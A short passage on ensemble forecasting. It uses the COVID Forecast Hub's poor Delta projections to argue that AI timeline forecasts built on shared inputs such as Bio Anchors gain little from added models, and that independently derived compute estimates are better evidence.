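The Hub had the same problem with Delta. Its projections in those rounds combined eight or nine models but were worse than at any other time, partly because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast. Adding more models would have helped only if some of them had allowed for this. The same is true of AI forecasting models that take their inputs from one another. A model that estimated the compute requirement in a completely different way and still produced a similar date would be better evidence than several more based on Bio Anchors.
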